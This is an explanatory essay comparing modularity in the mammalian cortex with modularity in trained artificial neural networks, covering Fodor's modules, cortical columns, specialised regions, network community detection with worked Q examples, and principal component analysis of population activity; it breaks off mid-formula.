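# Modularity in the cortex and in trained artificial neural networks

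## What counts as a module in a network of neurons

Modularity is the division of a system into parts, called modules, that can be distinguished from the rest by their connections, their function or both. Neuroscientists apply the word to the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain. Machine-learning researchers apply it to artificial neural networks, the trained programs behind image recognisers and chatbots. The two groups often mean different things by it. According to *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026), evolutionary biologists associate modularity with the capacity to evolve, neuroscientists with energy efficiency and specialised function, and AI researchers with anything from stacked layers to "expert" sub-networks that run only on some inputs. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and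 Goodman, 2021) likens modularity to artistic beauty, because people agree that it is valuable but cannot define it precisely.

### Neurons, units and training

A cortical neuron is a cell that receives signals from other neurons through contacts called synapses. Some inputs raise the voltage across the cell's membrane and others lower it. When the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse called a spike down its output fibre to the synapses it makes on other cells. Experimenters often summarise a neuron's activity as its firing rate, the number of spikes per second. Neurons are so densely wired that a single one can have up to thousands of connections. In *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) reconstructed about a cubic millimetre of one mouse's brain and found more than 200,000 cells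 and half a billion synapses.

An artificial unit keeps the bare outline of this. It has a single number for its activity, usually with no spikes at all. To compute that number, the network multiplies each incoming activity by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed curve, the activation function. Units usually come in layers, and Yang and Wang (2020), in *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, write the step from one layer to the next in a form that simplifies to

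r′ = f(W r + b)

Here r and r′ are the vectors of activities in one layer and the next, W contains the weight of each connection between them, b contains the biases, and f is the activation function.

The weights start out random, and training changes them. Supervised learning uses inputs with known answers, such as images of handwritten digits labelled with the correct digit. A loss function, L, measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers. Back-propagation works backwards from the output layer to calculate how L would change if each weight increased slightly. Stochastic gradient descent then moves every weight θ a small step in the direction that reduces L, Δθ = −η ∂L/∂θ, where η sets the size of the step. Training repeats both steps on one small random batch of examples after another.

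Nothing in that procedure requires the network to form modules. Every example changes the same weights, so practice on one item alters performance on others. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), shows this in a network that learns to pronounce written words. Extra training on "dint" improved its pronunciation of "tint". Training on "pint", where the "i" is long, made "tint" worse, and training on "comb" had little effect. One has to measure whether such a network ends up dividing its work among separate parts.

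Networks also differ in how signals travel. In a feedforward network, they pass in one direction, from the input layer to the output layer. Units in a recurrent network also connect back to one another, so their activity depends on activity a moment earlier as well as on new input. This gives the network a memory, which it needs for tasks such as watching a noisy cloud of moving dots and then reporting which way most of them went. A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each position. In every layer, an operation called attention mixes information from other positions into each list, in proportions that the network computes anew for each text. A small feedforward network then processes each position separately, and the layer adds the results of both steps to that position's list.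 The "neurons" in a language model are usually the units of these small feedforward networks.

### Four senses of the word

In psychology, discussion of modules builds on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), which treats them as mental systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists the nine features he gave them. Fodor's modules deal with a restricted subject matter, run automatically, work fast, deliver fairly simple outputs and keep their intermediate steps out of consciousness. They have fixed neural circuitry, break down in characteristic ways and develop on a characteristic schedule. The ninth and most important feature is informational encapsulation, which means that a module cannot draw on information stored elsewhere in the mind while it processes its input. The usual example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two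 equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The lines still look unequal to a viewer who has measured them and knows they are equal.

A system needs most of the nine features, to an appreciable degree, to count as a module. Fodor thought perception and language qualified but reasoning did not, because anything a person knows may be relevant to what that person should believe. Whether perception and language qualify is also disputed. When a cough replaces the first sound of "\*eel", listeners hear "wheel" if the sentence goes on to mention an axle and "peel" if it mentions an orange, so their knowledge seems to affect what they hear. Defenders of encapsulation reply that in many cases of this general kind, knowledge affects attention or later judgement instead.

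In a second sense, based on wiring alone, a module is a group of neurons with many or strong connections inside it and few or weak ones to the rest of the network. A network that divides into such groups has structural modularity. The common measure, Q, is the share of connections that fall inside groups minus the share expected if the same connections ran at random. For example, if two equal groups are fully connected inside and have a tenth of the possible connections between them, about 91 per cent of all connections lie inside a group. Chance would give 50 per cent, so Q is about 0.41. The maximum for two equal groups is 0.5.

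Other researchers define modules by function. In *Modularity in cognition* (2006), Barrett and Kurzban based modularity on functional specialisation and dropped Fodor's requirements of automatic operation and encapsulation. Applied to a brain or an artificial network, their concept counts any region or scattered set of cells as a module if it contributes to one task or one kind of information much more than to others.

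In the newest sense, a module is a separable subspace of neural activity. The activity of every neuron at one moment, written as a list of numbers, marks a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A subspace is a set of directions in that space, and a direction may combine many neurons. Suppose two neurons carry two quantities, *a* for judging colour and *b* for judging shape, and the first neuron's activity is *a* + *b* while the second's is *a* − *b*. Both neurons respond to both quantities, a property called mixed selectivity. If *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, the activities are 4 and 2. If the first neuron is silenced, the activities become 0 and 2, which give wrong values for both *a* and *b*. If the average of the original activities, 3, is instead subtracted from each, 1 and −1 remain, so the colour value is gone but the shape value is intact. Each quantity therefore has its own direction,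 even though both neurons carry both quantities. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, count such separable subspaces as modules and place them in a formal hierarchy with modules made of whole neurons.

### Why one kind of module need not be another

A network's structural modules need not match its functional ones. Two well-separated groups of neurons may do the same job, in which case the network has structural modules but no division of labour. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found in small trained networks that even strong separation in the wiring need not produce specialised groups. Conversely, imagine that only twenty neurons handle smell, and that each is connected to cells all over the network but not to any of the other nineteen. They are a specialised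 part, but no analysis of the wiring would pick them out as a group.

Separable subspaces need not match modules in the wiring either. The sum-and-difference code above could use a hundred neurons that are all connected to one another. Q would then be zero, but the two directions would still be separable. Conversely, two well-separated groups of neurons might both register only brightness, which the animal uses to judge the time of day and to decide whether to seek shade. Removing a direction from their activity could not then harm one of these judgements without harming the other.

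Specialised neurons and separable subspaces are only partly independent. The two-neuron example has separable subspaces but no specialised neuron. A network can also have specialised neurons without separable subspaces. If one set of neurons serves only colour, while all the others serve both colour and shape along the same directions, the colour neurons are specialised but shape has no subspace of its own. If shape also had dedicated neurons, the two features would have separable subspaces, because the activity of any set of neurons forms a subspace.

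Fodor's sense differs from the other three because it concerns where a system gets its information. A densely wired group with few incoming connections is still open if those connections carry the animal's expectations and change the group's output. Conversely, a chain of thirty neurons, each passing its result to the next, is sealed if nothing except the input enters from outside. This holds even if the last neuron sends its result to a thousand cells elsewhere, so that far more connections leave the chain than stay in it.

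A specialised group of neurons need not be sealed off from outside information. A group that only recognises faces, for example, might consult a memory of who was due at the party. Sealed systems can also share the same neurons. One circuit for timing short intervals could serve speech while a person listens and rhythm while the same person drums, with each system drawing only on its own data and no neuron dedicated to either. If both systems represent the interval along the same direction of activity, they have no separable subspaces. Systems with separable subspaces may still be open to outside information, since the belief that bananas are yellow could shift the colour value and leave shape unchanged. *From Action to Cognition* points out that Fodor argued mainly for functional modules and did not require each to occupy one circumscribed area.

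### Selective damage and selective response

To find a specialised part, most researchers first record activity and look for a selective response, meaning that a cell or region responds more to one thing than to another. This is relatively easy, but it can mislead. Béna and Goodman, borrowing a comparison from Ralph Adolphs and David Anderson, liken it to looking at a picture of a car's speedometer, which shows the car's speed but almost nothing about what moves it.

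Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, found a signal of this kind. They recorded electrical activity in two visual areas of monkeys that were judging motion or form, and calculated how well it predicted each choice, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. When they silenced the local neurons with a drug, the score for a fast component of the activity fell from 0.521 to 0.501. The score for a slower component fell only from 0.526 to 0.521, even though the local neurons had stopped firing and could no longer influence the choice. These effects are small, but they show that activity in an area can track a decision without helping to make it.

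Ablation tests the part directly by switching off chosen neurons, or replacing their activity with something uninformative, and seeing what fails. In people, strokes and injuries disable neurons by accident. In an artificial network, the experimenter sets chosen units to zero or removes a direction from the joint activity, as in the two-neuron example.

The loss of one ability while others survive is weak evidence for a separate module. Some patients with brain damage cannot identify faces but still recognise other objects, perhaps because faces are harder and any damage to a general recognition system would affect them first. *The man who mistook his neuropsychologist for a popstar* weakens that explanation by describing a patient, known as CK, who could identify faces but had severe trouble with everyday objects. Opposite losses of this kind make a double dissociation, in which damage to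 part A impairs task 1 and spares task 2, while damage to part B does the reverse. Bullinaria gives an example from reading. Patient KT read every regular word and every made-up word correctly but only 47 per cent of irregular words, while patient WB read 90 per cent of real words but could not read even the simplest made-up ones. Many psychologists concluded that the brain has one route for looking words up and another for sounding them out.

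Saha and colleagues call double dissociation the gold standard for establishing modularity and selective response a proxy for it. They rank the two correctly, but double dissociation has well-known flaws. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003), gives the example of food allergies. One person can eat peanuts but not prawns, and another can eat prawns but not peanuts, yet we don't conclude that the two foods have separate digestive systems. Similarly, two tasks may doubly dissociate even though they share nearly all their machinery and differ in one small component each, or share all of it and differ only in whether a back-up exists when some piece breaks.

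*Commentary on Thomas* describes a trained network from Plaut (1995) in which damage to one set of connections mainly hurt the reading of abstract words and damage to another mainly hurt concrete ones, although neither set was a module for either kind of word. Both sets took part in reading both kinds, but concrete words have more features of meaning and so relied more on one of the sets. Juola and Plunkett, in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, obtained apparent double dissociations from a network with a single mechanism. They attributed these to the two tails of a bell curve, since a network damaged often enough will produce some results that look selective by chance. Bullinaria is less sceptical. He argues that most such cases disappear once one excludes very small networks and confounds such as word frequency. He also insists on checking whether the patients merely have different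 amounts of damage to one shared resource, which can leave one patient better at task 1 than task 2 and another the reverse. In that case the less damaged patient will usually do better on both tasks, so a convincing double dissociation requires each patient to outperform the other on one of them.

An ablation that changes nothing is no safer to interpret. Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area of the monkey brain track evidence as it builds up for a decision, yet two earlier studies silenced the area and found little or no effect on choices. In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) silenced about one and a half times as much tissue, and the monkeys at first chose the option on the side opposite the silenced area less often. In most sessions they recovered nearly completely within 500 trials while the neurons stayed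 silent, so other tissue had taken over. An experimenter who averaged over the whole session might have concluded that the area played no part in the choices.

Artificial networks remove some of these difficulties. The experimenter can record every unit, ablate any set of them in a fresh copy, and compare the result with thousands of random ablations of the same size. If the weights stay fixed, the network cannot relearn between trials, though an existing back-up pathway can still hide the effect of an ablation.

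With tests of this kind, the two main questions are which of these four kinds of modularity, if any, brains and trained networks share, and whether having it would make a network more transparent, so that people could find out from its internals what it computes and why it acts as it does. Fodor, writing about minds, argued that a science needs "joints" to carve nature at, subsystems that behave in isolation much as they do in place, and that the more a process draws on everything at once, the less anybody understands it. He had encapsulated systems in mind, and it is much less obvious that a dense cluster of connections or a direction in a space of thousands of units would serve as a joint in the same way.

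## Columns, specialised regions and connected groups in the cortex

Neuroscientists have looked for modules in the cortex at several scales. Columns are a fraction of a millimetre across, specialised regions span roughly a centimetre, and groups of strongly connected regions can extend over the whole brain.

### Columns

In the 1950s Vernon Mountcastle lowered fine electrodes into the part of an anaesthetised cat's cortex that receives signals from the body. *The life of the cortical column* (Haueis, 2016) describes how a colleague built a liquid-filled chamber to absorb the brain's movement from heartbeat and breathing, which would otherwise have shifted the cells away from the electrode. Mountcastle could then record from single cells for hours and sort them by whether they fired when he bent the hairs, pressed the skin, rotated a joint or stimulated deeper tissue. When the electrode went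 straight down, nearly all the cells in its path responded to the same kind of stimulus at nearly the same place on the body. When it went in at 45 degrees, the place shifted gradually along the way. Mountcastle inferred that the cortex contains vertical columns of cells with similar responses, each at most half a millimetre wide.

Anatomists at the time thought of the cortex as a stack of six horizontal layers, and Mountcastle's co-workers were so doubtful that they asked not to be named as authors. Mountcastle and the anatomist Tom Powell repeated the work in monkeys and traced the electrodes' paths through slices of stained tissue. The kind of response changed about every 500 micrometres, but there was no visible border in the tissue at those points, so the doubts had some anatomical basis.

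David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel applied the method to the visual cortex. In 1958 they spent hours showing a cat light and dark spots without getting a response from the cell they were recording. The cell fired rapidly when the edge of a glass slide cast a moving shadow on the cat's eye. Many cells in this area respond best to an edge or bar at one particular angle. This preferred angle stayed about the same along an electrode path perpendicular to the cortical surface, but along a slanting path in a monkey it turned by about 10 degrees every 25 to 30 micrometres. Da Costa and Martin (2010), in *Whose cortical column would that be?*, give 0.5 to 1.2 millimetres of cortex as the distance over which the angle turns through a full 180 degrees.

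The same tissue has a second system of columns, which groups cells by the eye they prefer. This system is easy to miss in normal cats, because 85 per cent of the cells respond to both eyes. Hubel and Wiesel noticed it clearly only after they had cut an eye muscle in newborn kittens to give them a squint. Almost every cell then responded to one eye alone, and cells that preferred the same eye lay together. In monkeys these groups form stripes 0.25 to 0.5 millimetres wide. A visual neuron can belong to both systems, since it can prefer both an angle and an eye. The columns in both systems are curving slabs rather than pillars.

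The word "column" is used for structures of several sizes. Mountcastle later introduced the minicolumn, a vertical string of perhaps 80 to 120 neurons, some 30 to 50 micrometres across. A column of the original kind is about ten times as wide. A hypercolumn, which contains a full set of preferred angles, is about a millimetre across. In *The columnar organization of the neocortex* (1997), Mountcastle argued that each area of the cortex is made up of many small local circuits with the same basic design, though circuits in different areas may differ. If so, columns would be good units to divide the cortex into, since understanding one would explain much of the area it belongs to.

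Many connections between cortical neurons cross the boundaries of columns. Haueis and Margulies (2026), in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, cite evidence that 90 per cent of synapses connect with neurons more than 100 micrometres away from the minicolumn. Da Costa and Martin examined where single neurons in the cat's visual cortex make their synapses. For pyramidal cells in the upper layers, the cluster of synapses around the cell body is about 600 micrometres wide, enough to cover a whole hypercolumn. A cell that prefers vertical bars can therefore make synapses among cells that prefer horizontal ones. Columns of this kind are groups of neurons with similar responses, and nobody could find their edges from the connections alone. The boundaries are clearer in the barrels of rodents, which are separate patches of cortex that each receive input from one whisker.

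Many areas also have few or no columns. The primary auditory cortex has maps of different sound features, but these often occupy only some layers. In MT, a visual area that handles motion, cells sensitive to depth lie in irregular patches across the map of movement directions.

Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams (2005) raised a more damaging objection in *The cortical column: a structure without a function*, concluding that the column may have no function at all. They compared species and individuals, and found little relation between having columns and having the ability the columns were supposed to serve. Rats and squirrels have cells sharply tuned to angle but no orientation columns. Cats have whiskers but no barrels, while guinea pigs have barrels but do not sweep their whiskers to explore. Among squirrel monkeys, 30 per cent of the animals examined had no eye stripes, and others had them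 in only part of the visual cortex, but their vision was intact, so normal sight in this species does not depend on the stripes.

That does not quite follow, because a structure can help without being necessary. Bush and Mainen (2015), in *Columnar Architecture Improves Noise Robustness in a Model Cortical Network*, simulated a square millimetre of the upper layers of cat visual cortex. With cells arranged in columns, the network settled on the pattern for a noisy stimulus faster and more accurately than with the scattered arrangement found in rodents. An ordinary eyesight test could easily miss such an advantage. But the model shows only that columns could be useful. Its columns grouped cells by the angle they respond to, so it doesn't explain what the missing eye stripes would have done for the squirrel monkeys.

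Haueis and Margulies recommend that researchers stop treating the column as the common building block of the cortex but keep studying columns where they exist. Those who still want a building block can use the "canonical microcircuit" that da Costa and Martin favour, a typical pattern of connections between excitatory and inhibitory neurons in the different layers. Researchers do not yet know whether this pattern holds for all mammals. Even if it does, they could use it to predict fairly well which connections to expect in a piece of cortex, but not to divide the cortex into separate working parts, because the pattern has no fixed boundaries.

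### Specialised regions

Larger parts of the cortex are better candidates for functional modules. In people, the evidence comes mostly from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. It measures these changes in voxels, blocks of tissue that are usually a few millimetres wide and contain a very large number of neurons. *The fusiform face area* (Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun, 1997) reported a patch on the underside of the brain that responded more strongly to faces than to common objects in 12 of the 15 people scanned. Kanwisher's review *Functional specificity in the human brain* (2010) described other specialised regions, including ones for places, bodies, written words and thinking about other people's thoughts.

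According to *An efficient multifunction fMRI localizer for high-level visual, auditory, and cognitive regions*, virtually every neurotypical person has these regions, and 14 minutes of scanning is enough to find them in one individual. But their exact positions vary from person to person, so a researcher who wants to study someone's face region has to locate it in that person first.

Some specialised parts of the cortex are networks of several regions. The best studied is the language network, in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left. *Causal Contributions of the Domain-General (Multiple Demand) and the Language-Selective Brain Networks* summarises evidence that this network responds to spoken and written language, but not to music, mathematical expressions or computer code. In *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks*, 52 people read sentences and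 lists of made-up words under six sets of instructions, from just reading to answering questions about the meaning. Comparing responses to the sentences and the made-up words identified the same voxels under all six. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024), in *The language network as a natural kind*, argue from such findings that the network is a real unit of the brain's organisation, distinct from the systems for hearing speech sounds and those for reasoning.

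Much of that reasoning, including arithmetic, logic and other demanding formal tasks, draws on the multiple demand network. This network lies mainly in the frontal and parietal lobes of both hemispheres and responds to difficult tasks of many kinds. In the reading experiment, it responded to both sentences and made-up words when people had a task to do. It is specialised only in a loose sense, since the tasks it responds to are linked by the effort they require.

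A third network responds when people think about what others believe or want. This response could be a side effect of language processing, because experimenters often use stories to study it. *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli* reports a test of this possibility with stories, dialogues, films and wordless animations. The test measured how closely each network's activity matched across people who followed the same material. The language network's advantage over the network for other minds was greater for material with words, and in wordless material the match was closer in the network for other minds. The difference in wordless material was modest (0.095 on a scale of correlations, p = 0.035), but it was in the direction expected if the two networks are separate.

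The fourth network, for intuitive physics, is the least clearly separate. In *Functional neuroanatomy of intuitive physical inference* (2016), Fischer, Mikhael and colleagues showed people unstable towers of blocks. Some frontal and parietal regions were more active when people judged which way a tower would fall than when they judged its blocks' colours. These regions overlap with those for planning actions and using tools, and the researchers did not claim that the regions serve only physics. AI researchers have since used these four networks as a template for finding specialised neurons in language models.

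The evidence above shows that parts of the cortex respond selectively, but it matters more which abilities fail when a part stops working. In *Fluid intelligence is supported by the multiple-demand system not the language system*, Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues (2018) studied 80 patients with brain lesions. They used scans of healthy people to estimate how much of each patient's damage fell in each network. The amount of damage to the multiple-demand network predicted how far a patient's problem-solving had declined, while damage to the language network did not. The reverse was true for verbal fluency, the ability to produce many words quickly. Because this double dissociation was found across a large group, it is less likely to result from researchers selecting two extreme cases. However, the network locations were averages across healthy people, so they only approximate the boundaries in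 any one patient.

Temporarily disrupting visual regions gives similar results. Pitcher, Charles and colleagues (2009), in *Triple dissociation of faces, bodies, and objects in extrastriate visual cortex*, applied magnetic pulses through the skulls of healthy volunteers to three neighbouring regions. Pulses over a face region made it harder to tell faces apart but did not affect bodies or objects. Pulses over the second region affected only bodies, and pulses over the third affected only objects. The fusiform face area lies too deep for the pulses to reach, so the experiment used a different face region.

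Averaging brain scans across people can blur neighbouring specialised regions together, making them look like one general-purpose region. Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, is the classic example, because researchers have linked it to speech, action, working memory and control of attention. Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012), in *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca’s Area*, analysed each person separately and found two sets of subregions, one quite specific to language and the other active in many tasks. *Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs* extends this finding to much of the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobe. Patches for language, thinking about other people's minds, and imagining past or future events sit next to control regions, and group averages hide the sharp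 boundaries between them.

Luiz Pessoa doubts that finer maps will solve the problem. In *Understanding brain networks and brain organization* (2014), he argues that each region takes part in many functions and each function needs many regions. The amygdala, for instance, is known as the seat of fear but also contributes to attention and judgements of value. On this view, a region's function depends on what it is connected to and working with at the time, so researchers should describe each region by its profile across many kinds of task. Grouping regions into networks helps, but Pessoa expects networks to have mixed profiles too.

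In the largest test of how widely information spreads, the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of many research groups, trained 139 mice on a single task. A visual pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre and earn water. For a stretch of trials, the pattern had an 80 per cent chance of appearing on one side, and then the favoured side switched without warning. The mice still chose correctly 58.7 per cent of the time when the pattern was invisible, so they were using those odds.

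In *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025) report recordings from 699 probes that twelve laboratories inserted into 279 brain areas, both inside and outside the cortex. They separated the signals into 621,733 sources of spikes, many of which mixed several neurons, and 75,708 of these passed strict tests for being single cells. Activity related to the coming movement and responses to the reward appeared almost everywhere in the brain. Signals about the visual pattern were more limited, appearing briefly in the classical visual areas and then in some midbrain and hindbrain regions, where activity built up and also reflected the choice.

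These results are strong evidence against the idea that each kind of information stays in its own region, but much weaker evidence against specialisation in what each region contributes. A signal about movement may reach an area that has no part in producing the movement. In monkeys' visual areas, for example, slow electrical activity still predicted the animals' choices when a drug had stopped the local neurons from firing. The map also covers only one task, and a mouse deciding which way to turn a wheel doesn't need many of its specialised abilities. The evidence from people is compatible with both specialised regions and widespread signals if specialisation is a matter of degree. Damage to the language network impairs language far more than arithmetic, even if some signals about arithmetic reach that network.

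### Connected groups

A third approach ignores what the parts do and looks only at how they connect. Researchers represent the brain as a graph, a set of nodes with connections between them. The nodes may be neurons or whole regions. They then look for structural modules by searching for the division with the highest Q. The physicist Mark Newman's formula for this measure is

Q = (1/2m) Σᵢⱼ [Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m], summed over all i and j in the same group

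Here Aᵢⱼ is 1 if nodes i and j are connected and 0 if not, kᵢ is the number of connections node i has, and m is the number of connections in the whole graph. The term kᵢkⱼ/2m is the expected number of connections between i and j if each node kept its number of connections but the connections were placed at random. Garcia, Ashourvan and colleagues, in *Applications of community detection techniques to brain graphs*, explain that two nodes with many connections are more likely to share one by chance than two nodes with few.

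Take six nodes that form two triangles, *abc* and *def*, and add one connection between *c* and *d*. There are seven connections, so 2m = 14. Nodes *c* and *d* have three connections each and the other four have two. Treat each triangle as a group:

- The sum counts each connection twice, once from each end, so the three connections inside a triangle contribute 6.
- The nodes of a triangle have 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 connections between them, so the expected terms add up to 7 × 7/14 = 3.5.
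- Each triangle therefore has a surplus of 2.5, and Q = (2.5 + 2.5)/14 ≈ 0.36.

Other divisions give a lower Q. Moving *c* into the other group reduces it to about 0.12, and putting all six nodes into one group reduces it to exactly 0.

One can try every division of six nodes, but a large graph has far too many to try, so researchers use shortcuts such as the Louvain algorithm. It moves single nodes between groups as long as Q rises, then treats each group as a node and repeats the process. Different runs may give different answers, and Garcia and colleagues warn that a large graph often has many quite dissimilar divisions with almost the same Q. They advise running the search many times and reporting how much the results vary.

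Q also has a resolution limit, so it can miss small groups in a large graph. Merging two groups changes Q by (1/m)(e − K₁K₂/2m), where e is the number of connections between them and K₁ and K₂ are the total numbers of connections their nodes have. For the two triangles, e = 1 and K₁ = K₂ = 7, so merging lowers Q as long as 49/2m is greater than 1. If the graph also contains a separate cluster with 18 connections of its own, the total m rises to 25 and 49/2m falls to 0.98. Merging the triangles then raises Q, even though their own connections have not changed. Researchers can counter this by multiplying the expected term by a resolution parameter, γ. Any γ above about 1.02 would separate the triangles again. Researchers usually try a range of values and look for groups that persist, but there is no single correct setting, and the brain may have groups within groups.

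The result also depends on the choice of nodes. If a brain atlas with badly drawn boundaries merged *c* and *d* into one region, the graph would have five nodes and six connections, in the shape of a bow tie, and the highest possible Q would be only 0.11. Two divisions would tie for that score, because the merged node fits equally well with either side. If the atlas merged each triangle into a single region, the graph would have two nodes and no groups to find.

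Researchers who study the human brain must also choose how to divide it into regions. Bertolero, Yeo and D'Esposito (2015), in *The modular and integrative functional architecture of the human brain*, found no agreement on the best atlas and repeated their analysis with five. They scanned 24 people at rest and connected two regions if their activity rose and fell together, keeping only the strongest 15 per cent of correlations. With one atlas this gave 11 modules. Their method does not maximise Q, but the Louvain algorithm, which does, gave similar results. Two regions with correlated activity may have no nerve fibre running between them, because a third region can drive both.

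They then asked whether the groups also divide the brain's work, using a database of 9,208 experiments on 77 tasks. For each region they calculated how evenly its connections spread over the modules:

P = 1 − Σₛ (kₛ/k)²

Here k is the region's total number of connections and kₛ is its number of connections to module s. A region with eight connections inside one module scores 0, while a region with two connections to each of four modules scores 0.75. When a task required more mental functions, regions with high scores became more active on average, but regions with mostly local connections did not. Bertolero and colleagues infer that the modules work fairly independently and that the well-connected regions coordinate them. The maps of modules and functions resemble each other, but the evidence that the modules work independently is weaker, because a region could receive quite different information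 from elsewhere without any change in its average activity.

*Modular Brain Networks* (Sporns and Betzel, 2016) reviewed many studies of this type and found modules in maps of both nerve fibres and correlated activity. The modules often match known functional systems, but a match is not guaranteed. Researchers have linked the default mode network, a group of regions that are active together at rest, to memory, mind-wandering, thoughts about the self and much else. Haueis and Margulies argue that its discovery identified a connected network without settling what the network does for thinking. Visual area V4 belongs in the middle of the visual system by its responses to colour and shape, but it has more connections than any other area in a map of the macaque's nerve fibres. Pessoa adds that a clustering algorithm gives one way of dividing overlapping networks, so its groups need not be the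 brain's "true" subnetworks.

Groups of neurons can also extend across anatomical areas. Jia, Siegle and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-regional module-based signal transmission in mouse visual cortex*, recorded from neurons in six visual areas at once and used the timing of their spikes to estimate which cells tended to fire just before which others. They grouped neurons with similar patterns of leading and following, and found two groups that both extended through the six areas. One seems suited to passing visual signals forward, while the other appears to collect inputs and process them further through feedback. An analysis with one node per area could not have found either group, because each area contained members of both. These modules differ slightly from Newman's, because neurons were grouped by the similarity of their partners, whether or not they had many connections with one another.

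Finding out what separation between connected groups does requires disturbing one group and watching the rest. Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) did this in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*. Mice felt an object with their whiskers, waited about a second, and then licked to the left or right. During the wait, neurons in a frontal area on both sides of the brain maintained activity that predicted the coming lick. When the researchers used light to silence the area in one hemisphere, the correct activity returned quickly after the light went off. When they silenced both hemispheres, the information about the choice did not return, so the intact side must have supplied it after one-sided silencing. Cutting the fibres between the hemispheres showed that each side could also maintain the activity by itself.

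Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, recorded from both hemispheres at once to find out why the disturbance did not spread. The memory was robust only in mice whose hemispheres were separate enough that one kept its activity going while the other was disrupted. The connection between the hemispheres also passed on consistent information and blocked corrupted signals. The two hemispheres are connected groups that hold the same memory, so they have structural modularity without a division of labour. Silencing just one of them could therefore give the false impression that the area hardly matters.

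Structures other than the opposite hemisphere may also act as backups. In *Cerebellar Contribution to Preparatory Activity in Motor Neocortex*, researchers disrupted the same frontal activity from a distance, by using light to activate cells in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. The activity recovered quickly when they stopped, even if they had done this on both sides. Other cortical regions or deeper structures may have kept track of what the mouse needed to do. The brain can also reorganise over longer periods. In *Functional reorganisation and recovery following cortical lesions*, a preliminary study, macaques did worse on a memory task after damage to the left frontal cortex. About eight weeks later, their performance had improved, and activity in the remaining frontal regions was again largely correlated. After a second lesion on the other side, performance recovered only weakly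 and the correlations did not recover.

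## What principal component analysis of population activity can show

Researchers look for separable subspaces by analysing the activity of many neurons together, because maps of columns and graphs of connections cannot reveal these subspaces. They usually use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which population activity varies most.

### From a table of activity to components

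PCA starts with a table, X, that has one column for each neuron and one row for each condition, such as a stimulus or a moment during a movement. The entries are usually firing rates, often averaged over repeated trials. The calculation has four steps:

1. Subtract each neuron's average from its column. This step, centring, leaves only departures from the average, so a neuron that fires fast but steadily contributes nothing.
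2. Calculate the covariance matrix, C = XᵀX/T, where T is the number of rows. Its diagonal contains the variance of each neuron. The other entries are covariances, which are positive for two neurons that rise and fall together and negative for two that do the opposite.
3. Find the eigenvectors of C, the directions v for which Cv = λv. Multiplying an eigenvector by C changes its length but does not turn it. If v has length 1, the factor λ, called its eigenvalue, equals the variance of the activity along v.
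4. Sort the eigenvectors by eigenvalue. The first principal component is the direction with the most variance, the second has the most remaining variance among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on.

Each eigenvector has one entry, called a loading, for each neuron. Multiplying each neuron's centred activity in a condition by its loading and adding up the products gives the component's value in that condition.

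The full list of eigenvalues is the spectrum. Researchers often reduce it to one number, the participation ratio:

D = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio D is exactly k. If one eigenvalue is much larger than the others, D is close to 1. Different spectra can have the same D. Wang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity*, give the example of eigenvalues 7, 7 and 1 and eigenvalues 9, 3 and 3. Both sets give a D of 2.27, but the first describes a flat disc of activity and the second a shape more like a cigar.

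### Two populations with the same spectrum

Suppose a signal *a* has a variance of 4 and an unrelated signal *b* has a variance of 1. In population 1, neuron 1 carries *a* and neuron 2 carries *b*. In population 2, neuron 1 carries (*a* + *b*)/√2 and neuron 2 carries (*a* − *b*)/√2. Four conditions are enough to run PCA on both populations. The activities below are already centred.

| *a* | *b* | Population 1, neuron 1 | Population 1, neuron 2 | Population 2, neuron 1 | Population 2, neuron 2 |
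|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.12 | 0.71 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0.71 | 2.12 |
| −2 | 1 | −2 | 1 | −0.71 | −2.12 |
| −2 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2.12 | −0.71 |

The covariance matrix of population 1 has the rows (4, 0) and (0, 1), and that of population 2 has the rows (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5). Both matrices have eigenvalues 4 and 1, so in each population the first component accounts for 80 per cent of the variance and the participation ratio is 25/17, or about 1.47. The eigenvalues therefore cannot show whether each neuron carries one signal or both, but the loadings can, because they are (1, 0) and (0, 1) in population 1 and (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) in population 2.

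A formula from Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026), in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, explains the coincidence. For N neurons, the participation ratio equals

D = N / [1 + v² + (N − 1)(m² + s²)]

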